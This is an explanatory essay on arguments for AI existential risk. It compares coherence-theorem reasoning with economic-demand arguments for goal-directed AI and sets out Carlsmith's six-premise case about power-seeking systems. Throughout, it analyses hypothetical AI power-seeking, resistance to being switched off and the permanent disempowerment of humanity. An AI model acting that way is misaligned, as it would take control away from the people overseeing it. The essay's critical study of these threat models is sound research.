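# AI risk arguments that ground agency in economic demand instead of coherence theorems

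## What coherence theorems say and why AI risk arguments used them

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems could kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future. Most arguments that this risk is serious include the premise that a very capable system will pursue goals. This premise is not obvious, because a calculator is extremely good at arithmetic but doesn't pursue goals, and a machine that is good at nearly everything might not either.

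In this debate, pursuing goals means choosing actions for their expected outcomes. Researchers call this goal-directed agency, and it comes in degrees. A chess program searches for moves that lead to checkmate and plans nothing beyond the game, while a person may plan thirty years of work around retirement.

Researchers have given two main arguments for expecting advanced AI to pursue goals. The older one uses coherence theorems, which are results in the mathematics of rational choice, to conclude that a sufficiently intelligent system will have goals. The newer, economic argument is that people will build goal-pursuing systems because such systems are useful and make money. Joseph Carlsmith, who made the newer argument at length in his 2021 report on power-seeking AI, wanted to avoid the mathematics, and Richard Ngo, who made a related argument in 2020, rejected the utility framework behind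 it.

### Expected utility and the money pump

Expected utility is a way of scoring uncertain options. Each outcome has a number, called its utility. An option's score is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. An agent maximises expected utility if it always takes the option with the highest score.

Suppose an agent's utilities are 10 for outcome A, 6 for B and 0 for C. A coin flip between A and C is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the agent prefers to have B for certain. If the chance of A rises to 70%, the gamble is worth 7 and the agent takes it. The agent's preference switches at 60%, where both options are worth 6. B's utility of 6 therefore describes the agent's choices, because it marks the odds at which the agent will give up B for a chance at A.

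Some patterns of choice fit no such numbers. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible. Suppose the agent will also pay 1 dollar to swap what it holds for something it prefers. If it starts with A, a trader can charge it a dollar to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. The agent then holds what it began with and is 3 dollars poorer, and the trader can start again. Decision theorists call this a money pump.

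The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which patterns of choice do fit. Their theorem is about preferences over lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with given probabilities. An observer can describe an agent as maximising expected utility if, and only if, its preferences satisfy four axioms. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, states them formally; in plain words they are:

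- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds the first at least as good as the second, or the second at least as good as the first. If both hold, it is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble that might yield X to the same gamble with Y in X's place, whatever else the gamble might yield.
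- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y.

An agent that satisfies the axioms can be described as maximising expected utility even if it calculates nothing and has no numbers inside it. The theorem doesn't involve a trader or any losses. Those come from separate money-pump arguments, which aim to show that an agent that violates an axiom can end up worse off by its own preferences. Writers on AI safety use "coherence theorem" loosely, both for the result that an agent whose choices break certain rules is open to a sure loss and for the result that choices that obey the rules look like expected utility maximisation.

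### From coherence to power-seeking

Thornley traces the use of these results in AI safety to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*. Omohundro offered a version of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem "derived from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then made the idea central to his case for AI risk. He pointed to a whole family of theorems, which he compared to spotlights all shining on the same mathematical structure, and argued that "sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent". Laid out in steps, the reasoning goes:

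1. If no utility function fits an agent's choices, the agent will in some situations throw away things it values.
2. A very capable agent will not do that.
3. So a very capable agent will act like an expected utility maximiser.
4. An expected utility maximiser pursues goals.
5. An agent with almost any goal has reason to seek power and to resist being switched off.

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018) gives the usual argument for the second step. If humans could spot a flaw in the choices of an agent much smarter than they are, the agent could spot it too. It might leave a flaw that is not worth fixing, but then humans should not expect to find a flaw they could exploit.

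The last step is called instrumental convergence, the claim that power, resources and survival help with most goals, so agents with very different goals tend to seek them. A system that wants to cure a disease and a system that wants to prove theorems both do better with more computers, and both fail if someone unplugs them halfway through. The claim describes what a system will do if it has goals, but doesn't establish whether it has any.

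Coherence theorems were meant to fill that gap. With them, one could argue from capability alone to goals, and from goals to power, without knowing who built the system or for what purpose. Shah separates two claims that are often conflated: that intelligence by itself lets one infer goal-directedness, and that humans are particularly likely to build goal-directed agents. Only the first would follow from mathematics. The second is a forecast about human behaviour, which developers could in principle prove wrong by building something else.

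The mathematical version strongly influenced the field. In a companion post, *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah recalls that the writing he read when he entered AI safety took for granted that a superintelligent agent must be maximising some utility function over the long-term future. Authors seldom called this an assumption, which made it hard to question. He therefore saw his job as finding the right utility function to put into the machine and had trouble imagining the problem any other way.

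### Shah's objection: any behaviour fits some utility function

Shah's quarrel is with the fourth step, from maximising expected utility to pursuing goals. His argument is a short construction. Take any policy at all, where a policy is a rule that fixes an action for every possible history of events so far. Now define a utility function U over histories and actions:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

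An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, and any departure lowers its score, so the policy maximises U whatever the policy is.

A machine that only twitches can be a perfect utility maximiser. The example is Shah's, and Grace (2021) discusses it in her reply to him, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Over ten steps, the machine scores 10 for twitching on schedule and 9 if it misses one twitch. It is also harmless, and more electricity or an escape from its owners would not raise its score, because it already has the maximum. The same reasoning applies to the victim of the money pump. If its utility function ranks going round the circle handing over dollars as the best possible history, it loses no utility by doing so.

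If every behaviour maximises something, then knowing that a system is a maximiser rules out no behaviour, and the system may still have no goals in the ordinary sense. Shah considers whether this leaves the theorem with any content. He notes that most of the axioms deal with probabilities, and that in a world without chance they require only that the agent's preferences over outcomes be transitive. Transitivity alone gives little reason to expect an agent to seek power. Ngo examined the dispute in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) and judged Shah broadly correct, though he thought the issue was more complicated than Shah had made it.

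The best reply restricts what the utility function can depend on. In *A simple toy coherence theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) concede that any policy can be made optimal by assigning rewards freely at every moment. They then assume an agent that values only the final state of the world. Coherence does constrain that agent, because it cannot value the trip round the circle for its own sake. If it values having money at the end, the 3 dollars are a loss.

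This reply seems right. Coherence matters for agents that care about outcomes some way in the future, which is close to saying that it matters for agents that already have goals. The disagreement is then about whether advanced AI systems will be like that, and someone still has to give a reason to think so. Training may provide one. If developers reward a system for results at the end of long tasks, a system that wanders in circles will score badly, and training will tend to remove the habit. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how people make AI, and it doesn't follow from any theorem about preferences.

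Grace's own reply is more modest. She writes that behaviour the coherence arguments permit "may still be discouraged by them", so the twitching machine is possible, but there may be some pressure away from machines like it. AI Impacts, the research group that published her post, similarly says that coherence does not logically require goal-directedness, though there may be some pressure towards coherence. The strength of that pressure depends on the circumstances in which people develop and use the system. Ronny Fernandez, in his *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound, but argues that a system's behaviour will seem goal-directed where it is actually a good idea to model the system as an expected utility maximiser. Few people would find it helpful to model the twitching machine that way.

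### Thornley's objection: an agent can avoid sure losses without complete preferences

Thornley attacks the argument's first step. He denies that any theorem shows, as AI safety writers have taken coherence theorems to show, that an agent that doesn't look like an expected utility maximiser is liable to follow a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some alternative is better in a way the agent cares about and worse in no way. Dominated strategies do not appear in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they concern the bets that an agent with inconsistent degrees of belief will accept, and they place no limits on its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. On Thornley's reading, Omohundro overlooks Completeness in his derivation.

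Completeness requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley argues that an agent who has to pick one may do neither, and calls this a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg need not give them one. No utility function fits an agent with such gaps, because it would have to assign the two options equal numbers, and then an extra dollar would break the tie.

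Agents of this kind may be vulnerable to a money pump. The agent starts with the egg. A trader offers the album in exchange, and the agent may accept because it does not prefer the egg. The trader then offers to return the egg for the album plus a dollar. The agent does not prefer to keep the album, so it may accept again, which leaves it with the original egg and one dollar less.

The argument is weak because the agent's preferences allow it to make both trades but don't compel it to. Thornley proposes that the agent follow a policy of never choosing an option if it has already turned down one it strictly prefers. After trading the egg for the album, it would then refuse to trade the album for the egg minus a dollar. An agent with this policy is immune to every money pump for Completeness.

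Thornley argues that the policy could never force the agent to act against its own preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which trades are coming, and that it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Suppose the agent has turned down A, and the policy now bars it from taking B because B is worse than A. The only other option is C, which is worse than B. By transitivity, C is also worse than A, so every option left after the agent turned down A was worse than A. An agent that reasoned backwards would have seen this and taken A, so it would never have faced the choice between B and C.

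The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives a money pump for each of the four axioms. Those for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity all assume Completeness, so an objection to Completeness also weakens the case for the other three.

Shah replied in the comments on Thornley's post, *There are no coherence theorems*, with a small theorem: if an agent puts a price on every switch between possible worlds, and no series of trades can exploit it, then its preferences are not circular. Shah considered this a substantive conclusion from a no-exploitation premise, so he held that coherence theorems do exist, and that a plain-English summary will always leave out some assumptions. Thornley answered that the result excludes only circular preferences, which is well short of expected utility. Shah agreed that there are no coherence theorems on Thornley's strict definition. Another commenter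 objected that Thornley needed a stronger case against Completeness itself and against other routes to exploitation.

A deeper reply is that the agent may act as if its preferences had no gaps. After swapping the egg for the album, it refuses to trade back for the egg minus a dollar, just as an agent that preferred the album would. If its policy always makes it act this way, the gaps may make little difference to anyone dealing with it. It is still disputed whether the policy always has this effect.

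The two objections have different consequences for risk. Thornley's removes a reason to expect maximisers, but an agent with preferential gaps can still have dangerous goals. The owner of the egg, for example, may be unable to rank it against the album and still go to great lengths to protect both from thieves. Shah's objection removes the reason to expect goals even if AI systems do turn out to be maximisers, so it better explains why people looked for other grounds to expect them.

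Neither writer claims to have shown that advanced AI will lack goals. In his exchange with Thornley, Shah says that nobody can argue for AI risk from coherence theorems alone, because one must also argue that the AI will be goal-directed, and that there are plausible arguments for this. He gives one in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, where he writes that economic efficiency makes a superintelligent system quite likely to be goal-directed by default. He adds that this is "not set in stone", whereas a consequence of the theorems would be.

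## The argument from economic demand, premise by premise

Set out in full, the economic argument runs in five steps:

1. Many tasks that people will pay for consist in bringing about an outcome in a complex setting.
2. Systems that plan toward outcomes do such tasks better or more cheaply than other systems.
3. Developers build whatever does valued tasks best.
4. So developers will build goal-directed systems.
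5. These systems have the kind of agency to which instrumental convergence applies, so they will tend to seek power.

Step 1 is a claim about tasks, and anyone can check it against the work people already pay each other to do. Step 2 is about technology and depends on what developers' methods are good at, so it could stop being true as those methods change. Step 3 is about markets, and partly about politics, because a government can ban a product that would have sold well. If all three steps hold and goal-directed systems are feasible, step 4 follows.

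Step 5 doesn't follow from the other four, so anyone who argues from demand to danger has to defend it separately. A system can choose its actions for their outcomes and still have a goal so narrow that extra power would hardly help achieve it.

### A shipment due on Friday

Suppose a firm in Rotterdam has to get a crate of machine parts to a factory in Milan by Friday. It could use a route planner that works like Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the rest of the work to the user. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as his model when he proposed "tool AI", meaning a system that gives answers on request and pursues no goals of its own. Or the firm could tell an AI agent to get the crate to Milan by Friday, and give it a budget, an email account and access to the booking systems.

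The first premise is that firms pay for results, and that getting those results means dealing with problems along the way. A firm that ships a crate to Milan, for example, is paying for the crate to arrive. A list of routes is worth money only because somebody will act on it, and whoever does may have to cope with drivers falling ill or customs offices rejecting forms.

Suppose a landslide closes an Alpine pass on Wednesday night. The planner can find another route in seconds, but nobody uses it until the dispatcher arrives at eight and starts ringing hauliers. The agent gets the alert at two in the morning and rebooks. This is the advantage claimed in step 2, and it depends on the agent being competent, because an agent that books the wrong train is worse than a dispatcher with a good map.

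If agents do deliver more reliably or for less money, freight firms will buy them, and companies that sell planners will add a button that makes the booking, and later a setting that makes it automatically. A freight firm's lawyers may slow this down, because the firm is liable for whatever the agent signs. If they don't stop it, steps 3 and 4 hold, and the firm owns a system that picks actions for their effect on the crate.

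A system that has to ship one crate by Friday would do better with a larger budget, and it would fail if someone switched it off on Thursday. But its goal expires on Friday, and seizing a railway would be a slow and expensive way to move the crate. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates three claims: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The shipment example supports the first claim but gives little support to the other two.

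Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that economic demand probably favors systems much less agentic than a machine that takes every available opportunity to advance its objective. Buyers value goal-directedness because they can hand over an objective and let the system work out how to achieve it, but they also dislike side effects.

But some customers will want more than one crate moved. A firm might tell a system to run its whole freight business for ten years and maximize profit, and money and influence would be useful to the system throughout that time. Training might also give a system a goal its owner didn't intend. Both possibilities would make step 5 more plausible, but they are further claims that a demand for agents doesn't establish.

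### Branwen's case against tools

The worry about incentives is that even if someone could build a safe tool, people would be strongly tempted to make it more general, especially if several organisations were competing. The worry is older than the essay that made it well known. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) credits it to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and to the independent researcher Gwern Branwen. The review also reports Eric Drexler's contrary view that automated AI research could become superhuman without containing an agent.

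Branwen published *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* in 2016 and has revised it since. The essay's economic argument, which Branwen calls the one "most commonly pointed out", is that buyers want the result. People using a map program want to be at their destination, preferably without driving, rather than to get good advice about the route.

The person who acts on the advice is also slow. Branwen applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says the time taken by the other parts of a process limits the gain from speeding up one part. As the software gets faster, removing the person therefore speeds up the whole job by a larger factor. Suppose a change of booking takes 10 minutes of computation and 10 minutes of the dispatcher's time. Removing the dispatcher cuts the job from 20 minutes to 10, which makes it twice as fast. If better software cuts the computation to 1 minute, removing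 the dispatcher cuts the job from 11 minutes to 1, which makes it eleven times as fast.

Branwen's example of this is "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. From around 2007, players increasingly won because the human on the other side had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. Chess is a favourable case, though, because the rules are fixed, everyone agrees what winning is, and mistakes don't lead to lawsuits. Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents elsewhere, but expects the economic pressure to remain.

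Branwen's more unusual claim is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. The gain can be large. Suppose a system has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1, and each example shows whether one point is above or below it. With random examples, it needs roughly 1/ε of them to locate the cut-off to within ε, or about 1,000 for an accuracy of 0.001. If it can choose its examples, it can pick the midpoint of the remaining range each time, which halves the range. It then needs about log₂(1/ε) examples, or about 10 for the same accuracy. Branwen also points to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which reached professional strength by predicting human moves and became superhuman only after it played against itself.

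Branwen adds a short proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, in which case it performs as well as a tool, and where acting helps, it performs better. Branwen says this requires that the agent have enough data to learn when acting is useless and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploring.

The proof compares the best possible systems, whereas step 2 is about the systems developers can build at a given price. Branwen also counts too much as an action. The essay's examples include neural networks that choose which part of a sentence to weigh most heavily, or how long to spend on a hard image. These choices improve performance, but they don't give a translation program any goals in the outside world. AlphaGo is closer to what step 2 needs because it planned toward an outcome, though only on a Go board. The economic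 half of the essay seems stronger because it concerns agents that act in the world on someone's behalf, which are the agents the risk argument is about.

### Shah's five arguments

In a January 2019 post, the one just before *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* in his series, Shah asked whether humans would build goal-directed agents. He considered five reasons to think they would, two of them economic, and rated them very differently.

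One economic reason to expect goal-directed AI is that people have goals and want AI to help with them. Shah replies that this requires only the person and the AI together to be goal-directed. If the AI is much more intelligent than the person, it will probably be best to delegate most decisions to it, so it may look goal-directed anyway. But the person could still decide each morning what the system should do, and the system could plan only for that day. Shah argues that such a system could be extremely useful without having any long-term goal. He doesn't claim that it would be safe, and thinks that very powerful planning over a single day probably wouldn't be.

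Shah finds the other economic reason stronger: goal-directed systems find solutions that nobody thought of. The standard example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol, which surprised expert commentators. Goal-directed behaviour is one of the few known ways for AI to exceed human performance, and Shah calls this a good argument. He still wants researchers to look for alternatives, such as a system that learns how humans reason and then reasons that way for much longer than a human could. A commenter doubted Shah's related suggestion that a system imitating a person could act without being goal-directed. The commenter argued that the imitator would have to do much the same goal-directed reasoning itself to predict what a person with goals would do in a new situation.

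The third reason concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can over time. In theory, this should produce an agent with a long-term goal. Shah observed that the agents of 2019 didn't behave as if they had one. They repeated what had worked before and coped badly with unfamiliar situations. They also learned from short episodes, whereas training an AI chief executive this way would mean running a company from start to finish many times. He concluded that developers would probably need some other method, and that the resulting systems might not be goal-directed.

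Developers did find another method, but the resulting systems look more goal-directed than he suggested they might. Developers train a large language model mainly to predict text and then build an agent around it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes how a user states an objective in ordinary language, the model makes a plan, and software carries out the plan and adjusts it as results come in.

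Shah gives little weight to the remaining two reasons. The first is that humans are both intelligent and goal-directed. But humans are only one example, or one of a few if octopuses and other animals count, and evolution produced them all by a blind search that AI developers need not copy. The second is that, as some people say, goal-directed systems are easier to predict, just as one can predict that Magnus Carlsen will win a chess game without predicting his moves. Shah doesn't see the appeal of this, because if goal-directed systems tend to cause catastrophes, building one makes a catastrophe easier to predict.

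He thinks goal-directed AI is the likely default, mostly because people can easily phrase what they want from AI as goals and because reinforcement learning researchers are trying to build goal-directed agents, though they had not yet succeeded.

### How strong the incentive is

Profit is only one of the pressures behind step 3. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) argues that firms with more agentic systems would probably earn more, because such systems can often do tasks more cheaply and effectively, but it also lists military advantage, scientific prestige and a lack of regulation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that competition between companies and between countries is already selecting for more autonomous AI. A developer willing to give up the profit may therefore still build agents because it fears a rival will.

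In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research institute RAND, Sytsma (2025) tried to quantify the economic part of the argument by simulating growth from 2025 to 2045 in two hypothetical worlds. In "Tool World" AI only makes human workers more productive, while in "Agent World" it can also replace them and copy itself. Agent World grew faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6, though Tool World grew faster in about 2% of the simulations.

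These figures provide less evidence about step 2 than they seem to. The model limits Tool World by the growth of the human population and removes that limit in Agent World, so most of the gap comes from the set-up, as Sytsma acknowledges. It also assumes that the agents are safe. The simulation does give a rough estimate of the economic gain if agents can replace workers, and governments would find it very hard to refuse a gain of several percentage points of growth a year.

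Step 4 no longer needs much forecasting. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, treats AI agents as already goal-directed because they pursue outcomes such as a finished coding task or a planned event. But the work customers value in them may not require much strategy. *45 Thoughts About Agents* (2026), a commentary from Second Thoughts, describes agents as comparatively weak at high-level decisions and says their benefit is to make execution cheap. If people kept choosing the larger goals and agents carried out the pieces, step 5 would be harder to defend. That division of labour may well not last, since customers also pay for high-level decisions.

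### Two neighbouring arguments

Shah separated the claim that intelligence by itself produces goals from the argument from demand. The coherence argument is not the only support for that claim. *Tools want to become agents* offers another route to agency that doesn't depend on demand either. A tool asked for the best plan should consider every resource its owner has, including the tool itself. The best plan for the crate might therefore begin with the firm handing the planner the firm's booking account, even though the firm only wanted advice.

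*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues both that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective and that companies build agents because it makes business sense. These arguments are worth separating because different facts would refute them. If customers preferred advice to having an AI act for them, or if the law required a person to approve every booking, the business argument would be much weaker, but the argument about training would be as strong as before.

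The other related worry is that economic competition will harm people even if no AI has goals. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control through the steady adoption of AI, without a sudden takeover by a misaligned system. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (August 2019), Shah imagined a similar possibility, in which AI systems gradually come to run the whole economy without ever deceiving anyone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is among the works that criticise this argument.

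In freight, for example, hauliers would replace their dispatchers with software that forecasts demand and fills in forms. Each haulier would save money, and none of the software would pursue any goal. The dispatchers would lose their wages and bargaining power, and if the same happens in every trade, most people may end up with little say over how the economy runs. This could happen even if steps 4 and 5 are both false.

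## Carlsmith's case: agentic planning and strategic awareness as useful properties

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, built a complete argument that AI could cause catastrophe around the kind of agent that people have reason to build. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and one of his stated aims was to avoid relying on models of "utility function maximization". He nonetheless regards the result as a version of the argument that has long driven worry about AI. Shah, who had disputed the inference from maximising utility to having goals, seems to have agreed, calling the report "a great investigation of the typical argument for existential risk" in the Alignment Newsletter.

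### The six premises

Each premise assumes the ones before it are true. All six cover the period up to 2070, because Carlsmith wanted a date that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see. The main reasoning doesn't depend on the date.

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that combine advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. These are APS systems, short for Advanced, Planning, Strategically aware.
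2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they meet in use, than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways because of problems with their objectives, and together they will do something like a trillion dollars of damage or more.
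5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That loss of power will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Premises 3 and 4 are about misaligned behaviour, which is unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price wasn't misaligned, because it was still pursuing the objective its designers intended. Carlsmith compares misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company, rather than giving a bad presentation.

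Premise 1 involves agency by definition, since a system that doesn't plan is not an APS system, however capable it is. Premise 2 is a forecast that people will have reason to build APS systems. If a theorem showed that every highly capable system plans toward goals, premise 2 would need only the claim that people want highly capable systems, which Carlsmith takes for granted. Without such a theorem, he has to argue that people who want capable systems will end up with systems that plan. A reader who expects other kinds of AI to do all the important work can accept premise 1 but reject premise 2, which the rest of the argument depends on.

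Carlsmith limits the argument to planners because they could do a different sort of damage. Contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. Similarly, an AI system that doesn't seek power may do a lot of harm with the power it already has, but it won't resist being switched off, so Carlsmith finds it much harder to see why people would fail to contain the problem. This may be too optimistic about gradual disempowerment, where the firms that profit from the software might resist switching it off even if the software wouldn't.

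Carlsmith later cut the report to less than half its length. The short version, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI", appeared in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. Thorstad has since published a criticism of the argument, which reproduces the chapter's six premises. They match the premises in the abstract of the 2021 report almost word for word.

The chapter uses a new term for the same idea of agency. Its premises refer to "relevantly powerful and agentic" systems, where the full list in the 2021 report refers to APS systems, but the three-part definition still applies. Premise 4 also drops its trillion-dollar threshold and requires only that systems seek power in "high-impact ways". In the conclusion, Carlsmith expects strong incentives among "many actors, of widely varying levels of social responsibility". The number of actors matters because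 a careless developer can still build a system after a cautious one has decided not to.

### Agentic planning

A system engages in agentic planning if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith's standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The traveller uses a model of the world that links possible actions to their outcomes to choose actions whose outcomes score well by the traveller's own criteria. Jerking a hand away from a hot stove seems more like a reflex than planning.

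Carlsmith includes the word "planning" to discourage people from calling systems agentic too loosely. People readily say that a microwave is trying to warm their soup, but few would say that it planned to.

A system can count as a planner without running any particular planning algorithm. It has to do something close enough to using a model to choose actions by their outcomes that an observer can predict its behaviour by assuming it does. Carlsmith applies the same standard to humans. People dispute whether human brains work this way, but we can predict that a traveller with a ticket to San Francisco will turn up at the airport without settling that dispute.

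This standard excludes Shah's twitching machine. The machine maximises a utility function, but the function is only a list of its twitches, so nobody can use it to predict the next twitch without already knowing what that twitch is. Carlsmith accordingly counts randomly twitching robots as non-planners. His test is close to the one Fernandez proposed in reply to Shah, but it doesn't mention expected utility.

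Thermostats fail the test less obviously. Treating a thermostat as wanting the room to be at 20 degrees predicts its behavior correctly on most days. But if someone tapes an ice pack to the sensor, the thermostat will heat the room to 30, which a system that understood the room and wanted it at 20 would not do. Forest fires, an example Grace often uses, are similar. A fire fairly reliably produces a burnt forest, but it has no model of the forest. Carlsmith's list of things that don't plan also includes bottle caps and balls rolling downhill.

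He also sets out what he is not assuming about a planner:

- It need not contain an explicit objective function, meaning a formula inside it that scores outcomes.
- It need not be helpful to think of it as maximising expected utility. An agent with Thornley's preferential gaps can therefore be a planner.
- Its objectives need not be simple, long-term or constant across circumstances.
- It need not plan in all circumstances. A system may plan once someone gives it a task and have no objectives between tasks.
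- It need not be a single unified system. Parts that don't plan can make up a whole that does, as in his example of an automated chief executive.
- It need not modify itself or go on learning while in use.
- It need not have any particular means of acting on the world, so a system that can only answer questions may qualify.
- Its plans need not be about the outside world, and may concern only how it divides its own computing effort over a task.
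- Observers need not be able to tell easily whether it is planning.

Several existing systems meet the definition. AlphaGo does, because it uses a model of the game to choose moves that lead to a win. MuZero, a later DeepMind program that learns its own model of each game, does too. As far as Carlsmith can tell, various self-driving cars also meet it.

Carlsmith is unsure whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, really plans. It carries out complex, flexible strategies over long games, but it may have learned which moves tend to work in which situations without representing their long-term consequences. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, is also an unclear case. A model trained to predict human writing might plan as it writes, but nobody can tell just by reading the output.

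A system that writes out a business plan counts as an agentic planner only if it chooses its words to promote an objective of its own. It could instead produce an excellent plan by continuing a text in the most likely way.

Whether a system counts as a planner by Carlsmith's definition can depend on what we include in the system. In today's language-model agents, the model writes a plan and software carries it out, so together they make and execute plans in pursuit of an objective. Such agents therefore seem to meet the definition, even if the language model alone does not.

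The definition is therefore easy to satisfy, which supports premise 2 but makes the later premises harder to defend. If almost any useful system counts as a planner, people will certainly have incentives to build planners. But a program that plans only how to divide its computing effort over a question has little use for money or influence. The definition also depends on objectives. Thorstad notes that many arguments from the usefulness of power to its pursuit assume that AI systems are well modelled as having and optimising goals, often in something like the expected-utility sense, and that this may not be obvious. Carlsmith drops expected utility but keeps goals, so a reader who doubts that objectives will be a good guide to what AI systems do can still object.

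Carlsmith concedes some of this, listing confusion about concepts such as agency among the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead. He is open to arguing without these concepts, only from how trained systems might behave in situations unlike their training. But he thinks the argument is strongest when it rests on the expectation that something like agentic planning will develop.

### Strategic awareness and advanced capabilities

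A planner has strategic awareness if the models it plans with are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment. This property comes in degrees. As a rough check, Carlsmith suggests asking whether those models would let the system answer two questions about as well as a human could: what would happen if it had more computing power, and what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off.

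AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the Go board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars lack it too. As he understands them, they combine route planning on a fairly crude map with short-term predictions about traffic, and neither would help answer a question about being turned off.

A system like GPT-3 might have the knowledge that strategic awareness requires and still not be strategically aware, because it would also have to use that knowledge in its plans. For example, a language model can explain why a coup needs the army's support without basing any of its own choices on that fact. A system can also be strategically aware without wanting power, just as an accountant can understand how embezzlement works without wanting to embezzle.

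A system has the remaining property, advanced capabilities, if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when performed at an advanced level, give significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. Many smaller systems working together can meet this condition, and they need not match humans at everything. Carlsmith deliberately set the bar low, and he accepts that some APS systems might not be very threatening. The three properties are closer to necessary conditions for danger than to sufficient ones.

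An agent that ships a crate from Rotterdam to Milan is a planner, and it may have a little strategic awareness if it takes into account that a larger budget would get it a faster lorry. But it is not an APS system, because arranging freight better than any human doesn't give anyone much power. Strong demand for such agents therefore doesn't establish premise 2, which requires that people have reason to build planners for work like research and political strategy, with models of the world broad enough to include power.

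Requiring strategic awareness also excludes some of what Branwen counted as agency. A translation program that decides which part of a sentence to weigh most heavily may be planning in a minimal sense, which Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning would allow. But it isn't an APS system unless it also plans using a model of the wider world.

### Flammable tables

Carlsmith uses the word "incentives" in an unusually broad sense, which he explains with an example about tables. Suppose people will pay a lot for tables, and the only or cheapest way to make one is with flammable wood. Carpenters then have incentives, in his sense, to make flammable tables, even if their customers would pay as much or more for tables that don't burn.

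In a hypothetical example, a wooden table costs 100 euros to make and sells for 200. A fire-resistant table costs 400 to make, but buyers will pay only 250 for it. The carpenter earns 100 euros on each wooden table and would lose 150 on each fire-resistant one, so he makes only wooden tables, even though every customer would prefer a fire-resistant one.

In the AI case, the table corresponds to a system that does valuable work, and its flammability corresponds to agentic planning and strategic awareness. To refute premise 2, one would therefore have to show that developers can do the work as well and as cheaply without planners, and that planners won't emerge anyway. Showing that customers don't care whether their software plans is not enough.

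Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect incentives to build agentic planners: they are useful, they may be the cheapest systems to build with available techniques, and they may arise as a by-product of making systems more sophisticated. Only the first reason describes demand in the ordinary sense, where buyers pay for what the planning does.

### Usefulness

Agentic planning is a general way of getting a particular result in a complicated setting. Carlsmith thinks it is especially powerful where the setting is new and offers few chances for trial and error. For example, a system that has booked the same lorry on the same road ten thousand times can usually repeat what worked before, but when a landslide closes the road for the first time, it needs to predict the result of each alternative before choosing one.

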